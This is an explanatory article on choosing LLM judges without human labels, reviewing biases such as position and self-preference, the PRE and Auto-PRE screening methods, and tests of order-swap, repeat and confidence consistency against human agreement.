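# Choosing LLM judges without human labels: tests of consistency, confidence and pertinence

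## What LLM judges are and why they need screening

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to assess a piece of text, usually an answer written by another language model. Developers use these judges to rank models, select training data and decide whether a new version of a system is better than the last. Human assessors remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which misses much of what makes an open-ended answer good. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that strong judges agreed with human preferences on general chat tasks more than 80% of the time. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites this result to explain the method's appeal. However, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text generation research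 in which fewer than 8% of the studies using an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment.

### What a judge does, and how to mark it

In pairwise judging, the judge reads two answers and chooses the better one. *PRE* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) gave its judges a news report with two summaries and asked for a single word, "one" or "two". If the report is about a bridge closure and only the first summary mentions the closure, the judge should answer "one". In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer alone. For this, *PRE* showed a single summary and asked for a whole number from 1 to 5, where 1 meant the summary had nothing to do with the report.

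Judge accuracy is the share of a judge's verdicts that agree with human labels, a human label being a person's verdict on the same answer or pair:

judge accuracy = verdicts that match the human label ÷ all verdicts

A judge that picks the annotators' preferred summary in 74 of 100 pairs has an accuracy of 74%. Guessing yields about 50% if every pair has a winner. Researchers commonly present each pair in both orders and average the results, so that always choosing the first summary doesn't improve a judge's accuracy. They can measure the accuracy of pointwise judging in the same way by turning scores into preferences. For example, if a judge gives one summary a 4 and the other a 2, it counts as preferring the summary with the 4.

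Correlation with human scores is a looser standard than agreement with them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low. Its scores rise and fall with the human scores, so the correlation is 0.95, but its Cohen's kappa is only 0.45. Cohen's kappa measures agreement after discounting chance, and equals 1 when two raters always agree.

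The human labels are uncertain too. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers labelled 400 pairs of answers and agreed on 266. On material like that, no judge can score close to 100%, and a judge that scores 75% may be closer to the practical ceiling than it appears.

### Three known biases

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Awuni and colleagues tested judges from four families of open-weight models and found that swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Stronger judges have less of this bias but still show it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after the swap.

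Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own model family. It is easy to mistake for good judgment, because a strong family's answers often deserve to win. To control for this, Awuni and colleagues held the answering family fixed and changed the judge. A judge from the same family gave the answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, finds self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but the reverse in Llama 3 8B.

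LLM judges can also prefer a worse answer because it is longer or more polished. Most of the models in *Judging the Judges* (2026) favoured longer responses, though Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM and human judges. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked how to simulate an external electric field when the orientation of the molecule was uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens (word fragments), but most of it covered general software syntax and only a few sentences addressed the user's actual problem. The judge, Qwen3-Max, gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

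### Good judges, bad judges and panels

Judges differ widely in how often they are right. Chu and colleagues tested eleven models as judges of summaries of BBC news reports (the XSum dataset) and of answers to questions with no single factual answer (NF-CATS). The table gives pairwise accuracy for seven of them.

| Judge | News summaries | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.7% | 78.2% |
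| ChatGLM-Pro | 69.5% | 70.4% |
| FastChat-t5-3b | 69.2% | 65.4% |
| Claude-1 | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 57.2% | 58.9% |
| RWKV-4-Raven-7B | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| Vicuna-7b | 49.5% | 53.0% |

The two models at the bottom do little better than chance. Size is a poor guide to how well the others perform. FastChat-t5-3b, with 3 billion parameters, beats the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2-70b-chat on both tasks. Han and colleagues found the same pattern among 54 later judges, where a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters tracked human scores about as closely as GPT-4 did (correlations of 0.818 and 0.811).

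These are old models, and with newer ones the problem has largely gone away on some tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to mark answers to very hard questions as correct or incorrect, and average accuracy was 96.5%. But the judges were shown the verified answer, and they also partly set the standard they were measured against: for 553 of the 600 items, the label came from a verdict shared by at least 90% of the judge set-ups under test. Accuracy was much lower on long documents in Chen, Dong and colleagues' benchmark, where outputs average more than 9,000 tokens and experts supply the reference verdicts. Without a reference answer or scoring guide, GLM-5.1 reached 61% and GPT-5.2 reached 46%. (Ties count as verdicts there, so a judge can fall below half.) The models' general strength did not predict which of the two would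 judge better.

A natural remedy is to ask several models and combine their verdicts. Such a judge panel can cancel out its members' individual biases, including their preference for models from their own family, but it also gives a vote to models that cannot judge. If one judge is right 81% of the time, two others guess and are right half the time, and all three err independently, the majority verdict is right only 65.5% of the time, because the two guessers sometimes outvote the better judge.

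The effect is milder in real panels. *Auto-PRE* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) pooled seven judges without screening them. In pairwise comparisons, the panel was less accurate than GPT-4 alone on replies in everyday conversation (74.1% against 80.9%, on the DailyDialog dataset) and on open-ended questions (75.4% against 78.2%), but very slightly more accurate on news summaries. When the same models gave scores from 1 to 5, the unscreened panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets. So weak members do not ruin every panel, and how much damage they do depends on the form of judging.

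A panel of competent judges can also do worse than its best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine well-known models decide whether one sentence follows from another. On one dataset, the majority was right 77.7% of the time and the best single model 84.2%. Kohli traces the shortfall to correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several judges make on the same items. Using the best judge alone would have been more accurate there, but Kohli could identify it only because 100 people had labelled every item.

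### PRE: an exam marked by people

Chu and colleagues proposed PRE (Peer Review Evaluator), a method that requires candidate judges to qualify. It is modeled on academic peer review, in which language models referee the output of other language models and a "chair" combines their ratings.

Each candidate judge is tested before it is used. For the news task, candidates judged summaries that human annotators had already compared, written by three models of uneven quality (GPT-3.5-turbo, FastChat-t5-3b and Alpaca-7b). The pairwise version of the test presented each pair in both orders. A candidate qualified only if its accuracy exceeded 60%, and its later votes were weighted by log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its accuracy on the test. With natural logarithms, this weight is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.41 at 60% and 1.10 at 75%.

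With this selection, PRE scored 74.4% on pairwise comparison of the news summaries, barely above GPT-4's 73.7%. The gain was larger when the judges gave scores from 1 to 5 (73.3% against 69.6%). Chu and colleagues also varied the pass mark and the weights. Changing either one alone made little difference, and performance dropped noticeably only when they admitted every candidate and gave all of them equal weight. This is probably because the formula gives a judge at chance level a weight of zero, so the weights largely screen the candidates even without a pass mark. But both the pass mark and the weights depend on how often each candidate is right, which was measured using human labels.

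Chen and colleagues estimate that PRE's exam costs about $115. That is a small sum, but large relative to the cost of the judging that follows. At their estimated price of $40 per million tokens, using GPT-4 to judge all 4,200 comparisons in one of their tasks would cost about $168. The same exam can screen new models without further labelling, so the expense recurs only for new kinds of material.

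How often the exam must be repeated depends on how well its results transfer. Chu and colleagues expected that a well-designed exam could serve several tasks. Auto-PRE assumes that what a judge needs can vary even between datasets for the same task, and repeats the selection for each dataset. PRE's figures give some support for repeating it. When scoring from 1 to 5, FastChat-t5-3b reached 62.9% on news summaries and 54.1% on open-ended questions, so it would pass a 60% threshold on the first dataset and fail it on the second. Labels also cost more when the material is longer or more specialised. Chen, Dong and colleagues paid experts about $2,260 to annotate 640 research reports.

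Chu and colleagues had already tried selecting judges without human labels, in a variant they called Auto-Exam. A candidate passed if more than 55% of its preferences stayed the same when the order of the material in the prompt changed. On the news summaries, using this check alone worked better than no selection but worse than the human-marked exam.

### Auto-PRE: one trait for each stage of judging

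Auto-PRE, which several of the same researchers at Tsinghua University developed, extends that idea. It replaces the human marking with three automatic tests, at a cost of less than $1 per exam, and its reported accuracy is close to that of the human-marked version. The design starts by dividing a judgment into stages. There is an instruction (the prompt that sets the task), a content (the answers under assessment) and a response (the verdict). Each stage gets one trait that a good judge ought to have:

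- **Consistency**, at the instruction stage. Features of the prompt that have no bearing on quality, such as the order of the answers, should leave the verdict unchanged.
- **Pertinence**, at the content stage. The judge should prefer an answer that addresses the question to one that is better written but off the point.
- **Confidence**, at the response stage. The judge should be surer of its verdict when the comparison is easy than when it is hard.

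None of these tests requires anyone to know the right verdict on the answers the judge will eventually assess. The consistency test compares a judge only with itself. The other two use pairs whose construction shows which answer is better or which comparison is easier.

The exam has a test for every stage of judging, but those tests don't cover everything that can go wrong, so Chen and colleagues claim too much when they call it complete. A judge could pass all three tests and still miss a false statement in a relevant answer. The exam also has no dedicated test for self-preference, which Auto-PRE counters mainly by drawing judges from different model families.

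The choice of traits rests on an analogy with human reviewers. The method's preprint, *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2024), presents all three as marks of an excellent human evaluator in academic peer review and cites two earlier works for them. One of these, *Imperfect referees* (Zhao, Chi and Heuvel, 2015), analysed anonymised reviews from two computing conferences, looking at the referees' authority, their self-reported confidence and the order in which each referee wrote reviews. Confidence helped to reduce bias on both of the study's measures, while authority helped on only one. Order mattered less than either.

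This support is partial. Zhao and colleagues studied how confident referees said they were, not whether their confidence fell as papers became harder to tell apart. The order in which a person reviews papers is only loosely like the order of two answers in a prompt. They did not examine pertinence, which is closer to the other cited work, by Zeng and colleagues, who built a test of whether LLM judges can recognise answers that follow instructions. That evidence concerns LLMs directly. The published version of Auto-PRE is more restrained and cites the 2015 study only for confidence.

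The analogy therefore needs testing. Even if the three traits distinguish good human referees, a language model might have them for reasons unrelated to good judgment. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* mentions two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters. The test for each trait is whether the judges that have it also agree more often with human labels.

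To screen judges, an evaluator first builds test items from the dataset at hand: answer pairs to present in both orders, comparisons of known relative difficulty, and relevant answers matched with polished but irrelevant ones. The evaluator runs every candidate judge on these items, then sets the scores a candidate must exceed to be kept. The candidates that pass form a panel, with equal or unequal votes. Finally, the evaluator checks the panel against evidence the tests did not use, either the verdicts of other judges or a small set of human labels.

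## Testing whether a judge is consistent

An evaluator can check a judge's consistency by swapping the order of two answers, running the identical prompt again, or comparing several answers two at a time to see whether the verdicts fit a single ranking. These checks detect different faults, so a judge can score perfectly on one and fail another completely.

### Swapping the answers

Chen and colleagues run the order-swap test as follows:

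1. Draw *m* questions at random from the dataset, each with two answers, Y1 and Y2.
2. Show the judge the question with Y1 first and record which answer it prefers. Call this verdict T1.
3. Show the same question with Y2 first and record the new verdict as T2.
4. Count the questions on which T1 and T2 name the same answer, and divide by *m*.

Pc = number of questions on which T1 = T2 ÷ *m*

The evaluator must record which answer the judge chose, not its position. A judge that replies "the first" in step 2 and "the second" in step 3 has chosen Y1 both times. If the judge chooses the same answer both times for 83 of 100 pairs, Pc is 0.83, give or take several percentage points of sampling error. The judge passes if Pc exceeds the pass mark.

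A judge that always picks the first answer prefers Y1 in one order and Y2 in the other, so its Pc is 0. A judge that tosses a coin scores about 0.5, because two tosses match half the time. A score well below 0.5 therefore points to position bias and not just randomness. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Llama3-8B-Instruct gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of them, a Pc of 0.24. Their judges could also declare a tie, but a judge choosing at random among three verdicts would still score about 0.33.

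A changed verdict may also be due to chance. Chen and colleagues limit this by running their judges at temperature 0. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. At higher temperatures, random variation lowers Pc even if the judge has no position bias. Suppose a judge picks the same answer in 90% of runs, whatever the order. Two of its runs will match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so its Pc will be about 0.82.

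Like order, the wording of a prompt should not affect the verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reworded the judging instructions without changing their meaning and tried both versions on ten questions with two judges. In 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs, the answer that won most of the runs changed. An evaluator can test for this by changing the wording instead of the order in step 3.

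### Repeating the prompt

To measure repeat consistency, the evaluator runs the same prompt several times, with the answers in the same order and at the temperature the judge will have in real use, and counts how often the verdicts agree. This test detects randomness but not position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score when the order never changes.

Researchers measure agreement in different ways, so their figures can't be compared directly. Some report the share of runs that give the majority verdict. Others report how often two runs agree, or how often all runs do. If 86% of runs give the same verdict, two runs agree 76% of the time and three runs agree 64% of the time.

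Yagubyan measured consistency as the share of a judge's verdicts that match its majority verdict on the same task. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared pairs of answers to 29 tasks, 50 times each. At temperature 1, an average of 86% of verdicts matched the judge's own majority. Each judge was unanimous on about three in ten tasks, but on 28% of tasks more than a fifth of its verdicts went against the majority. The test was hard because the answers were close in quality (the judges gave them averages of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10).

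At temperature 0 the figure rose to 95%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining changes to technical variation in how the provider runs the models. Position bias could also explain them, because the order of the answers varied at random from run to run. GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on one task were still evenly split at temperature 0, as expected from a judge that always picks the first answer. Repeating each order several times and comparing the results would separate the two causes.

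Voting over repeated runs reduces inconsistency caused by randomness, but it doesn't correct errors the judge makes consistently. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time. A vote over 11 runs matched it 95% of the time, but requires 11 calls per comparison.

### Checking for cycles

Testing transitivity requires at least three answers to the same question. The evaluator has the judge compare every pair and looks for cycles. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking of the three answers fits its verdicts. Cycles suggest that the judge applies different standards to different pairs, such as rewarding detail in one comparison and brevity in the next.

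*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of answer sets that contain no cycle. This share depends heavily on the size of the set. Three answers make three pairs and eight possible patterns of verdicts. Six of those patterns contain no cycle, so a judge that picks at random avoids a cycle 75% of the time. Five answers make ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which 120 contain no cycle, so the same judge avoids a cycle 12% of the time. Scores are therefore comparable only between sets of equal size.

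*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tests judges for cycles in sets of three answers, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. It excludes sets in which the first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, as when B beats both A and C. In the remaining sets, a judge choosing at random would produce a cycle half the time. GPT-4o did so in 4.7% of them, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 15.3%.

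Position bias can distort this test in either direction. A judge that always picks the first answer will produce a cycle every time if the evaluator presents the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, but never if the last pair is A–C. This may be why some judges combine high transitivity with low order-swap consistency. When Mistral-7B compared summaries for Liu and colleagues, 95.1% of its sets of five had no cycle, but its Pc was only 0.60. Evaluators can correct for this bias by presenting each pair in both orders or by randomizing the order.

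The table shows how four imaginary judges would score.

| Imaginary judge | Order-swap consistency (Pc) | Repeat consistency | Sets of three with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0 | 1 | None or all, depending on the order |
| Tosses a coin | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 25% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 1 | 1 | None |
| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 | None |

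A judge that picks the longer answer gets the same consistency score as one that picks the better answer, so consistency tests cannot distinguish between them.

### What consistency implies about accuracy

Simple counting gives the exact relation between order-swap consistency and accuracy. Suppose that one answer in every pair is better and that the judge must choose one. On a consistent pair, the judge picks the same answer both times, so it is right twice or wrong twice. Let *a* be the share of consistent pairs on which it is right. On an inconsistent pair, it picks each answer once, so it is right in exactly one of the two orders. Its accuracy, averaged over both orders, is therefore:

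accuracy = Pc × *a* + (1 − Pc) ÷ 2

If Pc is 0.9, accuracy is 0.9*a* + 0.05. It can therefore be anywhere from 0.05, if the judge is wrong on every consistent pair, to 0.95, if it is right on all of them.

A judge's accuracy cannot exceed (1 + Pc) ÷ 2. A judge with a Pc of 0.6 is right at most 80% of the time, and one with a Pc of 0 is right exactly half the time. Awuni and colleagues' open-weight judges changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs after a swap, so their average accuracy could not have been above about 72%. A high Pc does not guarantee high accuracy, however. A judge with a Pc of 0.95 that is right on 70% of its consistent pairs has an accuracy of 69%, while a judge with a Pc of 0.6 that is right on 90% of its consistent pairs has an accuracy of 74%.

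Allowing ties changes the formula but not the upper limit on accuracy. Two inconsistent verdicts can then both be wrong, for example if the judge prefers Y2 in one order and declares a tie in the other when Y1 is better. At least one of them must still be wrong, because two different verdicts can't both be right.

The formula also makes some correlation between consistency and accuracy automatic. It can be rewritten as:

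accuracy = 0.5 + Pc × (*a* − 0.5)

If two judges are equally accurate on their consistent pairs, and better than chance, the more consistent judge is more accurate overall. The formula doesn't determine whether more consistent judges also have a higher *a*, so testing that requires human labels.

### Order-swap consistency and human labels

Liu and colleagues tested ten models, including Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and DeepSeek-chat-v2, on three tasks. The models chose the more coherent of two summaries, the document more relevant to a query, or the earlier of two events. They report that order-swap consistency, which they call commutativity, correlates strongly with agreement with human labels. However, they calculated this correlation within each model, across ten paraphrases of the prompt. It shows that a model judges better with prompts that make it more consistent, which helps in choosing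 a prompt for that model but not in deciding which model to use as a judge.

Ranking the ten models by published Pc gives nearly the same order as ranking them by published accuracy on summaries (Spearman rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings) and on documents (0.94). On event ordering, the correlation is only 0.47. Phi-3-mini had a Pc of 0.86 on that task and was the least accurate of the ten, at 60.2%.

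The correlation between consistency and accuracy on summaries appears to be more than a product of the formula. If the published accuracies are averages over both orders, the formula gives values of *a* from 0.63 for Llama-2-7B to 0.81 for DeepSeek-chat-v2. These values tend to rise with Pc, so the more consistent judges also tended to be right more often on the pairs where they were consistent, most likely because abler models do better on both counts. The correlation is good enough for screening, provided the candidates differ in ability.

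Transitivity is a weaker guide to accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.54 on summaries. It can also fall sharply while accuracy barely changes. When Liu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write out its reasoning before each verdict, the share of sets without a cycle fell from 94.8% to 74.0%, while accuracy went from 73.8% to 73.5%. DeepSeek-chat-v2 became less transitive and slightly more accurate. The researchers suggest that written reasoning may introduce a different standard in each comparison. Newer models seem to respond differently, as Feng and colleagues found that most of their judges became less consistent when they had to give a verdict without an explanation.

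When Chen and colleagues selected judges by order-swap consistency, four of seven candidates passed on news summaries, and they were the four most accurate. The same was true for everyday conversation. On open-ended questions, however, the check kept GPT-3.5-turbo, which was right 60.8% of the time, and dropped the more accurate FastChat-t5-3b, which was right 65.4% of the time. Compared with using all seven judges, selection raised the panel's accuracy by about 6 points on conversation (to 80.5%) and about 1 point on open-ended questions (to 76.6%). On news summaries, the two panels were about equally accurate (74.0% and 73.8%).

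### Sage

Feng and colleagues tested the criterion on newer models with Sage, a suite of 650 questions. The questions come from RewardBench2, a benchmark with known preferred answers, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has six answers. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of clearly different strength. In the hard set, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash and are much closer in quality. Graduate researchers also took longer on the hard comparisons, averaging 10.4 minutes each, compared with 7.3 for the easy ones.

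A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts per question and 19,500 for a full run. This costs less than $7 with an inexpensive model. Feng and colleagues then calculate two scores:

- **Intra-pair instability (IPI)** is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. It equals 1 − Pc, with ties allowed as verdicts.
- **Weak total order violation (TOV)** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking.

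To see whether these scores predict accuracy, Feng and colleagues compared them with the error rates of thirteen judges on two benchmarks. One was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing. The other was a set of 599 Sage questions with known preferred answers from RewardBench2. All the rank correlations were high:

| | Errors on LLMBar | Errors on RewardBench2 |
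|---|---|---|
| IPI | 0.802 | 0.890 |
| TOV | 0.791 | 0.879 |

The LLMBar result is more persuasive than the RewardBench2 result because LLMBar's items are separate from Sage's. The RewardBench2 comparison uses the same questions to measure consistency and errors, so more of the correlation may simply result from that overlap.

The two rows of the table are not independent evidence. Every pair with an inconsistent verdict needs at least one change before the verdicts fit a ranking, so TOV is always at least 15 times IPI. In practice it is hardly any larger. For example, Gemini-2.5-Pro's IPI on the easy set is 0.072, so its TOV must be at least 1.08, and it is 1.09. For all thirteen judges, inconsistent pairs account for at least 94% of TOV on the easy set. Sage therefore provides good evidence that order-swap consistency predicts accuracy, but little evidence about whether transitivity does.

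The next table shows how inconsistent some of the judges were. The last column shows how often the answer a judge prefers in a direct comparison also gets the higher score when the judge marks each answer alone, which is another kind of consistency.

| Judge | Verdict changes with order, easy set | Verdict changes with order, hard set | Scores match choices, easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 68.5% |
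| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 27.9% | 46.4% | 46.2% |

Feng and colleagues report in their abstract that Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 are both inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Their detailed results support that figure for Gemini-2.5-Pro but give 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Chance explains little of this inconsistency. The researchers calculate that a single verdict has at least a 97% probability of matching the judge's usual verdict on the same prompt, so random variation should affect no more than about 6% of pairs. Some of the inconsistencies are mild, though. A judge counts as inconsistent if it prefers one answer and then declares a tie, which is forgivable when the answers are almost equally good.

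The ranking of judges depends on the kind of consistency measured. Of the thirteen judges in the table, GPT-5-Chat has the closest match between its scores and its choices, but it is less stable under swapping than Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters. An evaluator who needs pointwise scores might reasonably rank these two models differently from one who needs pairwise verdicts.

A judge's consistency depends on its prompt as well as its model. When Feng and colleagues had judges write one scoring guide for each question and apply it to every pair of answers to that question, IPI fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. Each candidate should therefore be tested with the prompt that will be used in the actual evaluation.

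Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions, and their verdicts also changed with the order, on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels are an unreliable gold standard. But different students judged the two orders, so that no one would remember an earlier verdict. The figures therefore combine position bias with ordinary disagreement between people, and don't measure how consistent any one person is. A fair comparison would use two different LLM judges, one for each order.

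### Stable judges that disagree with people

Other studies have found judges that are highly consistent but agree poorly with humans. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), a small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions three times each. Nine people and two LLM judges scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100, with each LLM judge scoring every answer three times using the same prompt.

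| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human scores | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The nine people agreed almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them, so inconsistent human scoring does not explain the judges' errors. The judges made those errors consistently. Llama-3-8B was the more consistent of the two judges, but its scores were further from the human scores. The difference between the two judges' correlations is too small to mean much with 300 answers, but the difference in average distance is clear. Measuring consistency also did not reveal where the judges were weak. Llama-3-8B's correlation with human scores was 0.592 on factual questions but only 0.026 on mathematics.

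Tiwari's study shows that a judge can give highly consistent scores on repeated runs and still judge poorly, but its design limits what else we can conclude. Both judges are small and old. The GPT-2 model whose answers they scored has 124 million parameters, and its answers averaged about 130 characters. If most of those answers were poor, the judges had little variation in quality to detect, and that alone would lower the correlations. Tiwari doesn't report the judges' temperature, and near-perfect repetition would be unsurprising at a low one. Two judges are also too few to show whether more consistent judges tend to be more accurate. The judges scored one answer at a time, so the study doesn't test order-swap consistency.

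Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result on very different material in *Toward Cultural Alignment*. They generated 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes in five African communities (Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana). Members of each community and LLM judges scored how well the stories fitted the community's culture and marked the passages that influenced their scores, such as names, foods or forms of address.

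The researchers measured the overlap between marked passages on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated runs of the LLM judging overlapped by 0.78 on average, while people from the same community overlapped by only 0.42. The overlap between the LLM judging and the people was 0.22, even when partial matches counted. Some of this gap is superficial, because the LLM judges tended to mark whole clauses where people marked a few words. The overlap rose to 0.46 when only the type of cultural reference had to match.

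Repeat consistency was about 0.81 for both the Luo and the AmaXhosa stories, but the judges' overall scores correlated strongly with those of the Luo participants (0.82 to 0.89, depending on the judge) and only weakly with those of the AmaXhosa participants (0.26 to 0.40). Only two people scored the AmaXhosa stories, so the human average there is less dependable. Even so, an evaluator looking only at repeat consistency would have had no reason to trust the judges more in one community than in the other. The Xichangana stories were a partial exception, because repeat consistency was lowest there (0.68) and the judges also gave scores 36 to 45 points higher than the participants did.

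Yagubyan's study also shows that stable judges can be wrong, although it has no human labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini reached the same majority verdict on only 22 of the 29 tasks (76%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51). At least one of them must have been wrong on each of the other seven tasks, so their average accuracy was at most 88%. Repeating the prompt would not have revealed these errors, because each verdict already reflected 50 runs.

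### How the findings fit together

These studies measured different kinds of consistency, in different numbers of judges and at different temperatures, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other.

| Study | Kind of consistency | Judges | Temperature | Relation to human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Order swap | 7 | 0 | Judges that passed were mostly the most accurate |
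| Liu and colleagues | Order swap, transitivity | 10 | 0.7 for repeated runs | Strong for order swap on two of three tasks |
| Feng and colleagues | Order swap, fit to a ranking | 13 | Default | Correlations of 0.79 to 0.89 with error rates |
| Jahan and colleagues | Transitivity | 3 | 0 | Similar accuracy despite different cycle rates |
| Tiwari | Repetition | 2 | Not reported | High consistency, low agreement |
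| Ochieng and colleagues | Repetition | 5 | Not reported | High consistency, agreement varies by community |
| Yagubyan | Repetition in random order | 2 | 1 and 0 | No human labels |

The favourable evidence comes mainly from swap tests and the unfavourable evidence from repetition tests. This is expected, because when a judge's verdict changes after a swap, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so a judge with strong position bias will score badly on both consistency and accuracy. A repetition test doesn't detect that bias, or any other error that a judge makes every time.

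Feng and colleagues compared thirteen judges and found that the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate. Tiwari found two consistent judges that were not accurate. Both findings can be true because a correlation across many judges helps an evaluator rank candidates but doesn't guarantee that the highest-ranked one is accurate.

Temperature determines how much a repetition test can reveal. At 0, almost any judge will repeat itself, so a high score means very little. At higher settings, the score shows how firmly the judge favours one verdict. Liu and colleagues found that this stability, measured over ten runs at a temperature of 0.7, goes together with transitivity. For a judge that will run at such a temperature, stability also indicates how many runs a reliable vote will need, though it is not evidence that the verdicts are correct.

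Order-swap consistency is therefore the most useful of the three tests for screening, mainly for rejecting candidates. It works best when the candidates differ widely in ability, as they did in Feng and colleagues' study. Among judges of similar accuracy, differences in consistency may mean little. In Jahan and colleagues' study, three judges agreed with human preferences 68% to 69% of the time, although one produced cycles three times as often as another.

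## Testing whether a judge's confidence follows difficulty

The confidence test (Ps) measures whether a judge is more confident in its verdicts on a set of easy comparisons than on a set of hard ones. The swap test can't show this, because a judge can choose the same answer in both orders even if its confidence doesn't reflect how close the two answers were.

### Running the test

Chen and colleagues run the test as follows:

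1. Build an easy set by pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's answers to the same questions. They used GPT-4 and RWKV-4-Raven-7B.
2. Build a hard set by pairing the answers of two strong models. They used GPT-4 and Claude.
3. Ask the judge which answer in each pair is better, and tell it to output only "one" or "two".
4. Read off *p*, the probability the judge gave to the word it produced, and turn it into an uncertainty, −log *p*.
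5. Average the uncertainty over each set. The judge passes if the average is lower on the easy set.

Ps = 1 if average confidence is higher on the easy set than on the hard set, and 0 otherwise

Both sets must use the same task format, so that a judge needs the same skills for each.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so step 4 requires no extra work from the judge. With natural logarithms, a *p* of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of 0.105 and a *p* of 0.6 gives 0.511. A judge with a *p* of 0.9 on every easy pair and 0.6 on every hard pair therefore passes. It would fail if the two figures were swapped, a result that Chen and colleagues call a reversal of confidence.

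The logarithm gives extra weight to low-confidence verdicts, which can change the test's result. Suppose a judge's probabilities are 0.99 and 0.51 on two easy pairs and 0.74 on both hard pairs. Its average probability is higher on the easy pairs (0.75 against 0.74), but it fails the test because its average uncertainty is also higher on them (0.34 against 0.30).

A judge can pass Ps by chance, because the size of the gap doesn't matter. If a judge's confidence has nothing to do with difficulty, its average will still be slightly higher on one set, and about half the time that will be the easy set, so about half of such judges pass. An evaluator can reject most of them by requiring a gap larger than sampling error. Chen and colleagues' candidates typically had a standard deviation of about 0.25 in their uncertainty. With 200 comparisons in each set, the gap between the averages would have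 a standard error of about 0.025, so a gap below 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

### How easy and hard the two sets are

One example from Chen and colleagues is a news report about a man's body found in a field. GPT-4 and Claude both summarised it properly, while RWKV produced an imaginary conversation between Bob and Alice. Choosing between the GPT-4 and Claude summaries takes some care, but almost anyone could reject RWKV's.

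Chen and colleagues sorted models into strong and weak mainly by their rank on the September 2023 leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with two anonymous models and vote for the better one. GPT-4 ranked first of 28 models, Claude second and RWKV 21st. Evaluators don't need human labels for their own data, but the test still depends on human judgement through those votes. An evaluator who works with unranked models, or in a field where general chat is a poor guide to ability, needs another way to choose the strong and weak models.

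The leaderboard scores also indicate how far apart the sets are. GPT-4 scored 1193, Claude scored 1161, and a larger version of RWKV than the one in the experiment scored 939. Under the standard Elo formula, which converts a difference in scores into an expected result, GPT-4 would win about 55% of votes against Claude and 81% against that RWKV model. So even when the gap between two models is large, the weaker one still wins many individual contests.

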